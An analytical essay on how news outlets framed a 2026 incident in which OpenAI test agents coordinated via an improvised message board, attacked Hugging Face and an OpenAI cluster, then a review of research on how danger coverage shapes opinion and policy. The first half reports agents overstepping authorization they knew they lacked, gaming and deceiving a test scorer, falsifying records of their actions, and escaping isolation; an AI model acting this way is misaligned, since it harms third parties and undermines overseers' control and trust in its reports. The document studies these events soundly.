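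Both headlines attribute the idea of a rogue model to OpenAI. The word "rogue" doesn't appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which describes an "unprecedented cyber incident" and models "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Altman called it "a significant security incident". The same thing happened with GPT-2, when headlines credited OpenAI with calling its model too dangerous to release. The AP's later story also wrote that OpenAI had called this the first-ever incident of its kind. That is a defensible reading of "unprecedented", but the phrase "possibly the first of its kind" was Delangue's, and the AP omitted his "possibly".

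Time named OpenAI in its headline, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Booth wrote in the second paragraph that the breach was serious but "the immediate consequences were limited", and most of the article is about what OpenAI and lawmakers should change. The programmer Simon Willison described the breach more drily as "OpenAI's recent accidental cyberattack" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The Week was more dramatic, writing under the headline of *Rogue AI* (2026) that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own".

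All of these describe the same event, and none is simply false. But "rogue AI" presents the machine as the cause, which suggests that the remedy is stronger containment or not building such machines. Readers of "OpenAI lost control" are more likely to ask who was watching and what the law requires, because that headline attributes the event to the company. Booth writes that no law required OpenAI to disclose the attack, because the new rules in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

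### What the investigators found

In late July, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew how many agents had taken part or what they had been trying to do. Much of this became public on 26 August, when OpenAI and two AI risk research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their accounts. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning that models write out before they act.

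OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had already been using the board for several hours, over 90 per cent joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

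The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out what the correct flags must be. But some had read the published description of the test and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days on schemes to deceive the scorer they expected.

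The agents knew they had no permission. One agent's reasoning reads, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that such concerns very rarely changed what an agent did. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

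Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, always as a small trial. Wherever the agents' reasoning included a motive, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people at OpenAI. A human investigator would understandably still find this unsettling, since people read the same records.

METR's report has limits, most of which it lists. OpenAI chose the period it covers, which ended on 13 July, so the later takeover of OpenAI's own network falls outside it. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes every important removal.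 METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the data.

It used that computing power to run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so copies of the model did most of the reading. METR says the copies made a number of errors and that it can't rule out that they lied. The message counts and quotations are therefore the most reliable parts of the report, and findings that depend on classifying hundreds of agents by motive are less certain.

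### The five claims, one by one

The claim that the system acted on its own is well supported. People told the agents to hack only one program, through one weakness. Nobody told them to leave the test or attack another company, and OpenAI itself writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Unlike a spam filter, which also acts without asking, the agents chose a target, divided up the work and kept going for days.

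Whether the agents had goals of their own is disputed and depends on what counts as a goal. METR's software sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, which is a test-taker's goal. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, so the agents resemble the one that ran to the coin's old spot, in that they had learned something close to what their makers wanted. But 66 of the same 100 also showed a broader interest in getting hold of shared infrastructure or credentials, and gathering access because it may be useful later is a different goal from passing a test. Some stopped thinking about their own task altogether. One of them noted, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

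There is little sign that the agents were hostile. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The evidence also mostly suggests that, unlike Skynet, the agents weren't trying to protect themselves. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the others, and one gave another the go-ahead on condition that it accepted "permadeath". When Hugging Face revoked their access, at least one of the remaining agents guessed that the service might be down for maintenance and decided to wait. None of this directly tests what an agent would do if it knew that people were about to switch it off. A lack of malice also does little to help the victim, since these agents knew that they were trespassing and carried on.

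The agents did control infrastructure, but only computers. OpenAI says they gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and then to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They did not control weapons, hospitals or power stations. Booth is right that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, which is a reason to be careful about where people run such agents.

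Hugging Face stopped the models in about two days, and OpenAI began to end the tests on the day its alarm went off, so the claim that nobody could stop them is wrong. But for more than a week, nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI normally uses software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI made it afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

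### The case for calling it a loss of control

Logan Graham, who heads an Anthropic team that tests models for dangers, told his colleagues to remember "the first true AI safety incident". Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the AP that people should take it as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her and might be the last such warning anyone gets.

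The facts in the August reports make their case stronger than it was in July. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet and from each other, but they overcame both barriers. OpenAI repaired the service they had been abusing, but within days other agents had rebuilt the message board. The agents understood that what they were doing was not allowed. The damage was limited mainly by Hugging Face's defences and the agents' narrow aims. A more skilled model with a broader aim might have faced neither limit. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked Time what to expect from "future, much more powerful models" if nobody could contain this one.

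The word "first" is hard to support, because similar incidents had already been reported. According to The Decoder, METR had published a report in May that documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from isolated environments. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described another model that got out of its environment and posted to GitHub. The July attack was the most serious incident of the kind to become public up to then.

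The breach was a "loss of control" in the looser sense, because OpenAI did not readily stop the agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more strictly, for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, which was not true here. OpenAI leans towards the stricter use, writing that the incident shows "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents" without calling it one.

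### The case against "rogue"

Critics of the word say it hides what people decided. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) gathered their arguments in October in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worries about people who build and deploy these systems, hide behind the results, and then blame "a system from nowhere". He also points to a September analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which argued that human decisions, not rogue AI, caused the Hugging Face breach.

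OpenAI's own account supplies most of the evidence for this:

- It told models to hack and reduced the safeguards that would have restrained them.
- It left its monitoring software off.
- It gave them a test in which 198 of 898 tasks had never yielded a correct answer. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
- Its staff had seen early signs in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not grasp what the agents had been doing.
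- In later trials, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. She used to audit the kind of systems found in nuclear power stations, which often have no physical connection to the internet. The attack would probably have failed or ended sooner if any one of several choices had been different.

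The record doesn't support everything Higgins writes, though. He says the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do", but METR and OpenAI both say that these agents were supposed to work separately. His mistake has some basis, because OpenAI does train agents to cooperate on certain tasks and thinks the habit carried over. He also objects to the words "cheating" and "hacking", although the agents used stolen credentials and described the attack as unauthorised in their own reasoning. And he treats METR's report as the only working report, although Hugging Face, which was the victim and had no obvious reason to make OpenAI's models look clever, had published a long technical timeline in July.

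Another suspicion is that the disclosure was good for business. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, "which their investors read as a story of how powerful" they are. He also said the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing is evidence against a publicity stunt. Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI also says that it paused some of its training and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, which would be a large expense for publicity. But Thickstun could be right about how investors interpret such news, whatever OpenAI intended.

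The two camps disagree less than they seem to. An owner who leaves the gate open is responsible if the dog bites the postman, even though the dog did the biting. "Rogue" describes fairly accurately how the agents behaved in relation to their instructions, but it is a poor guide to who should answer for that behavior. Booth's headline is better on both counts because it includes the company's name and what it lost.

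### From rogue agents to an "AI society"

METR's figures prompted a second wave of stories. *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, lists "skynet" among the page's keywords. Higgins collects several other reactions. Peter Wildeford, of the nonprofit AI Policy Network, saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the messages, a widely shared blog post referred to civilisations, and a Time article called the episode "a watershed moment for human culture".

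The agents did organise themselves extensively, setting up personal mailboxes and rules for pausing work or vetoing a plan. One agent, which took over the research of the agent that had started the board, handed out hundreds of assignments. After another accidentally posted under the wrong name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. This is hard to describe without using words from human life, and METR and OpenAI use them too.

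The agents were also often poorly organised. One invited objections to a risky plan and went ahead after about 40 seconds without a reply. Others overwrote each other's work and complained about it. They confidently predicted when their computers would next restart, and were wrong. In the period METR studied, they never found the general way of fooling the scorer that they had been looking for. METR also warns that its analysis software may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which is an important caution for stories that describe them as a society.

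Most of the agents were copies of one model, running for a few days on similar tasks, which probably explains why they understood each other's clipped messages so quickly. Calling them a "society" is a stretch. They also differ from Skynet, which is one mind with one plan. Anyone worried about AI might reasonably find a group more troubling, because the others could persuade an agent that hesitated.

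### Other developers' models

Booth recalls a similar incident at Anthropic, which disclosed in April that Claude Mythos had gained access it should not have had. A researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was eating lunch in a park.

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) blamed the models as well as the mistake, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Unlike these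 models, which had been told they were in a simulation, OpenAI's agents in July knew that Hugging Face was a real company.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Neither company has ever been a nonprofit or capped its investors' returns. All four developers were testing the hacking ability of capable agents in isolated environments that failed to contain them, so OpenAI's change of structure is a poor explanation for the kind of incident that gave "Skynet Day" its name.

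## What danger coverage does to public opinion

Stories like those about "Skynet Day" could change how worried people are about AI, what they think the danger is, whom they trust, and what they want done. A story could have one of these effects without the others. For example, an article on rogue agents might make a reader more afraid of AI without reducing their trust in OpenAI, or make them want stricter laws without making them more afraid.

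### How much people worry

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times.

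In the first experiment, people who had read the five extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was only 0.31, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The headlines therefore had a small effect. The experiments did not test whether mentioning Skynet adds to it.

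Longer reading seems to change opinions more. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the participants took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The answers about society were about 147,000 times likelier if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't, so that change was almost certainly real. For safety testing the ratio was 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence for a shift, not its size.

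The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. The second set may have prompted gloomier answers regardless of the reading. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from AI, if developers went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and those who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. But a starting estimate of 50 per cent is hardly typical, and people who choose to attend an event about extinction may be unusually open to persuasion.

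The effect appears to grow with the amount of material, from five headlines to three articles to a whole event. But only Hoes and Gilardi used a control group. The readers of the three articles and the Harvard audience gave their opinions before and after, and could easily have guessed how the organisers expected their views to change.

### What they think the danger is

Critics of AI coverage often object to words such as "thinks" and "decides", which make software sound like a person. Hou and colleagues tested whether such words affect readers' opinions by giving another 718 people seven or eight pages about language models or about the software that recommends films and products. One version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understood how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers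 compared 13 opinions, including fear of losing control of AI. The evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions for 12 of them and was inconclusive for the other.

Explaining what AI is may matter more than the choice of verbs. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several definitions. The two most effective left people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to see it as sentient. Even so, only 21 per cent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

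Films helped form the public's picture of AI long before the current coverage. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of the AI films listed, which included *The Terminator*. In another survey it cites, 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't separate films from the other two. Cave and colleagues asked people in the UK about eight common stories about AI, most of which caused more concern than excitement. All of these surveys were done before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

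People who have seen *The Terminator* don't necessarily expect it to come true. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". They worried more about misuse than about loss of control, even after a summer of stories about agents that had acted on their own.

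### Whom they trust

The evidence on trust is the thinnest. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues measured trust in AI companies. Hou and colleagues came closest, using short scenarios to ask whether the user, the developer or the AI itself was most responsible for a harm. Reading the frightening articles apparently didn't make people blame developers more. However, one scenario was about a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, and people may assign blame differently when a company's models break into another company.

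Distrust of AI developers was already common. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Forty-two per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

If OpenAI's change of structure affected the public at all, it probably affected trust, because the 2019 articles about it mostly questioned OpenAI's motives. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same account of the July break-in and adding a paragraph about OpenAI's investors for half of them.

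### What they want done

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing a Skynet comparison. In March 2020 they gave a definition of AI to a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Some people also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some that it could solve many of the world's problems, some both and some neither. The text appeared with pictures of virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly robots or film villains, or with no picture. The villains were a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the evil robot of an *Avengers* film.

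Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 (against AI) to 4 (for it). The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. People who read neither sentence scored 2.50 on average. Those who read only the sentence about danger averaged 2.41 and those who read only the hopeful one averaged 2.59, but neither average differed significantly from 2.50.

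The combination of text and picture did matter slightly. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who got the sentence about danger with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who got the hopeful sentence with the virtual assistants. That gap probably exaggerates the effect, because with 16 combinations and about 120 people in each, chance alone would usually produce a gap of nearly 0.3 between the highest and the lowest. A fairer comparison is between the 2.22 and the 2.41 for everyone who read only the sentence about danger. This suggests that a picture of the Terminator makes a frightening text a little more effective but has little effect without such a text.

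The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that people supported a campaign against autonomous weapons to the same extent whether or not the question they were asked called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", but she thought the name affected how the press covered the campaign. "Skynet Day" may similarly bring the break-in to more people's notice without changing the minds of those who would have read about it anyway.

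Fear of extinction also seems to be a poor motive for political action. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six themes. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the result doesn't show that the extinction messages had no effect.

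*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only about 2 per cent thought so and also ranked AI among their top two political issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. But if people really believed that extinction was likely, one would expect them to rank AI higher.

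By September most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People want much the same for aircraft and medicines. If they thought the companies were building Skynet, they would presumably want development to stop.

### The distraction argument

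Some critics think that extinction stories draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and the growing power of a few companies. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives a fuller version of this argument, drawing on Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, known for her work on "surveillance capitalism". In this account, regulators spend time and money on a machine nobody has built. The largest companies come to look like the only ones who can keep AI safe, which helps them escape antitrust and privacy rules. The public accepts present harms in order to avoid a future catastrophe.

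El Louadi also wrote that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI. That claim became harder to defend eight months later, when OpenAI's agents chose a target and divided up the work of attacking it. But the distraction argument doesn't depend on extinction being impossible, because one of two real dangers can still get too much of the attention.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this argument and found little support for it. In the first, people who read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms 0.18 higher than the control group did on the five-point scale, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The only result that favored the argument came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms, if they happened, 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed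 statistical significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was a negligible 0.11 higher. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than extinction.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about jobs or bias. It is weaker evidence about attention, because people could say they were very worried about everything at once, whereas a front page has room for only a few stories.

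Polls also show little sign that worry about extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, and worry about extinction was also rising during part of that period. When YouGov asked about the effects of technology in general in early 2026, 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy, but only 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Allaham and colleagues found a similar balance in news coverage.

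The argument is stronger for campaigners. If messages about extinction are the least likely to make people act, organisations that lead with them may be wasting a chance to win rules that would help against both kinds of danger. For this reason, Trippenbach and colleagues, who also want to mobilise the public, recommend talking about jobs and children.

### What one sitting can't show about months of news

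These experiments measured opinions immediately after a single session. They overstate a story's effect if it fades within days, and capture little of it if it builds up with repetition. The control groups had also been exposed to earlier coverage. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no headlines in the experiment but had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, and if that had already alarmed them, five more headlines could add little. People outside experiments also choose what to read, and may skip an article that a researcher would have paid them to finish.

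Panel surveys question the same people more than once, so they can follow opinions for longer. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, used an American panel and found that reading technology news predicted later changes in support for AI. Watching science fiction was related to such changes only under certain conditions, which fits the weak effect of the Skynet pictures. The survey can't prove that the news changed anyone's mind, because people whose views are already shifting may start to read more about AI.

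### What the polls asked

In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent were somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that the combined figure had fallen from 46 to 36 per cent by the end of 2024. According to YouGov, it began to rise again during 2025, well before the break-in of July 2026.

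Opinions on the danger of AI don't seem very settled. In October 2025, Android Central (2025) covered a YouGov poll for Yahoo under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, but it seems more likely that many people agreed with whichever statement they were shown.

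Headlines about polls can be alarming in their own right. In September 2026, a Politico poll found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept close to that wording. Two other headlines seem to describe the same poll in stronger terms. Common Dreams used "fear" in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) used "terrified" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Someone who sees a moderate risk may not be afraid at all.

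| When | Source | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November to December 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| Early 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| May to June 2026 | Jain | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% of voters |
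| September 2026 | Politico, in Common Dreams | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

The 27 per cent from June and the 73 per cent from September can't show how much worry grew over the summer, because the first question was about what is likely and the second about what is concerning. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could truthfully say no to the first and yes to the second. Worry may well have grown, and a Reuters headline that month reported a record (*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026).

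### Whether "Skynet Day" frightened people

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in late summer 2026, while the share of conservatives slipped from 45 to 44 per cent. The rise among liberals is too large to be sampling error, and someone who remembers July's headlines might attribute it to them.

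The first problem is that the two readings are three years apart, a period that included the launch of several generations of AI models, Musk's trial and the argument over Claude Mythos. YouGov's figures for all adults fell and then started to rise again within that period, so at least part of the recovery came before the break-in. Polls with the same question just before and just after July are hard to find. The September polls are further complicated by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shortly before, with a public warning about extinction.

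The second problem is that conservatives did not become more worried, though they should have if stories about Skynet simply frightened whoever read them. Perhaps conservatives read different news, or trusted the same news less, or perhaps liberals had political reasons to turn against AI companies. Some of the gap between liberals and conservatives probably existed before July, since in YouGov's poll from early 2026, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

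The hardest problem, even with a perfectly timed poll, is that people learned about the break-in and encountered the Skynet comparison at the same time. Suppose that 40 per cent of people are worried before the news, that a plain account would raise the figure to 48 per cent, and that an account opening with Skynet would raise it to 50. The break-in is then responsible for eight points and the framing for two. If everyone read the Skynet version, polls before and after would show a ten-point rise but not how much of it came from each. The eight points might also be reasonable, because the break-in was real evidence about what AI agents can do.

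The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey about AI of 1,320 American adults, conducted between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, although Hugging Face had already announced the attack. If Annenberg asks the same people the same questions again, it can see whose opinions changed after OpenAI's admission, and whether they changed more than they had in the spring.

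To separate the effect of the framing from that of the event, researchers would have to vary the wording and keep the facts the same. They could randomly assign participants to four groups. One would read the Associated Press's opening about James Cameron's warning, another a version that begins with OpenAI losing control of its models, the third a plain account, and the fourth nothing. The researchers could then ask all four groups how worried they are, what they think the danger is, how much they trust OpenAI and whether they support new laws, and ask again a month later. This would test most of what the existing experiments leave open.

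## What danger coverage does to policy

Frightening coverage of AI could affect policy even if it changed few voters' minds, because officials follow the news too. A news frame might reach a law or a government order by three routes:

- It puts a subject on the agenda. Officials have time for only a few problems, and a run of alarming stories can move one of them up the list.
- It supplies the words officials use, so that a phrase from a headline turns up in a bill or the title of a hearing.
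- It makes one remedy look more natural than another. If the problem is a machine that nobody can switch off, a law requiring an off switch seems the obvious answer.

The first check is whether the coverage came before the law, since a headline can't cause a law that already exists. An effect on the agenda would be easiest to see if two similar incidents got very different amounts of coverage and Congress took up only the more widely covered one. Borrowed wording is easier to trace, because the phrase should appear in the news before officials use it and be missing from what the company and the investigators wrote. An effect on the remedy is the hardest to show. The clearest sign would be officials choosing a remedy that fits how the press framed the incident but doesn't address what happened.

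A serious incident also produces both headlines and hearings, so the two can rise together even if the headlines made no difference.

### Three cases before 2026

In 2016 General Paul Selva called the question of how much independence to give weapons the "Terminator conundrum". The subject was already on the Pentagon's agenda, since its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", dates from 2012. The phrase also didn't settle what the policy should be, because people can use the films to argue for or against building such weapons.

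OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, four months after the GPT-2 headlines. The coverage probably helped make OpenAI an obvious witness, though this is an inference. A more immediate reason for a hearing was a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which had spread widely in late May. OpenAI's timeline lists machine-written text as only part of its testimony. The subject was misuse, as it had been in OpenAI's announcement, so the "too dangerous to release" headlines don't seem to have turned the discussion towards machines that escape control.

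In May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. He had already warned of the danger in 2015, so he did not need the press to suggest this view to him. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a blog post from that year in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later in 2023, he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

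In this case, a developer warned legislators directly and proposed a new agency as a remedy. Congress did not create the agency. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### The June 2026 measures

The US government took its two most forceful steps on AI of 2026 before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so neither the break-in nor "Skynet Day" could have prompted them.

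President Trump signed the first, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

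This order addresses misuse by criminals and foreign adversaries through early access, faster repairs and prosecution. It doesn't mention a system that escapes its operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from making AI follow human values to protecting it and other systems from attack. That shift is away from the danger Skynet stands for.

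The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April. This is good evidence that a warning put the subject on the agenda, but weaker evidence that the coverage did, because Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch and they could have acted on that alone. The vocabulary also seems to have come from the industry. Just Security calls "frontier models" tech jargon "with its own sketchy origin story".

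The second step came on Friday 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company believed officials had learned of a way round the model's filters. It objected that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that a report from Amazon apparently prompted the order. On 30 June,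 Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, two models could do the same thing and the government acted only against the one with the frightening reputation. This would fit with months of "too dangerous to release" coverage having influenced officials. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February, which could also explain the difference. Anthropic is also not a neutral judge of its rival's abilities, and Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws in Epoch AI's tests. The coverage may have affected the government's decision, but nobody has documented that it did.

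Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July the administration cleared a wider launch. Three days later, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. This timing doesn't show that the review was careless, because the review covered what customers might do with a model after release, and the attack came from OpenAI's own tests.

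Critics with very different politics described the result in similar terms. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) called it a "licensing system in disguise". The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it "de facto licensing" and feared that a president could use it to reward friends and punish enemies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposed that a standards body lead the testing, because its agreements are public and the intelligence agencies' tests are secret.

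The voluntary framework that the June order called for was reportedly finished in early August, after the break-in. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) that the administration still hadn't released it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. July's events may have changed the framework, but there is no public text to check.

### Congress after the break-in

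OpenAI admitted its part in the hack on 21 July. Two days later, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act would require the leading companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Associated Press story about "Skynet Day" could not have influenced the bill because it was published on 26 July, three days after the bill was reported.

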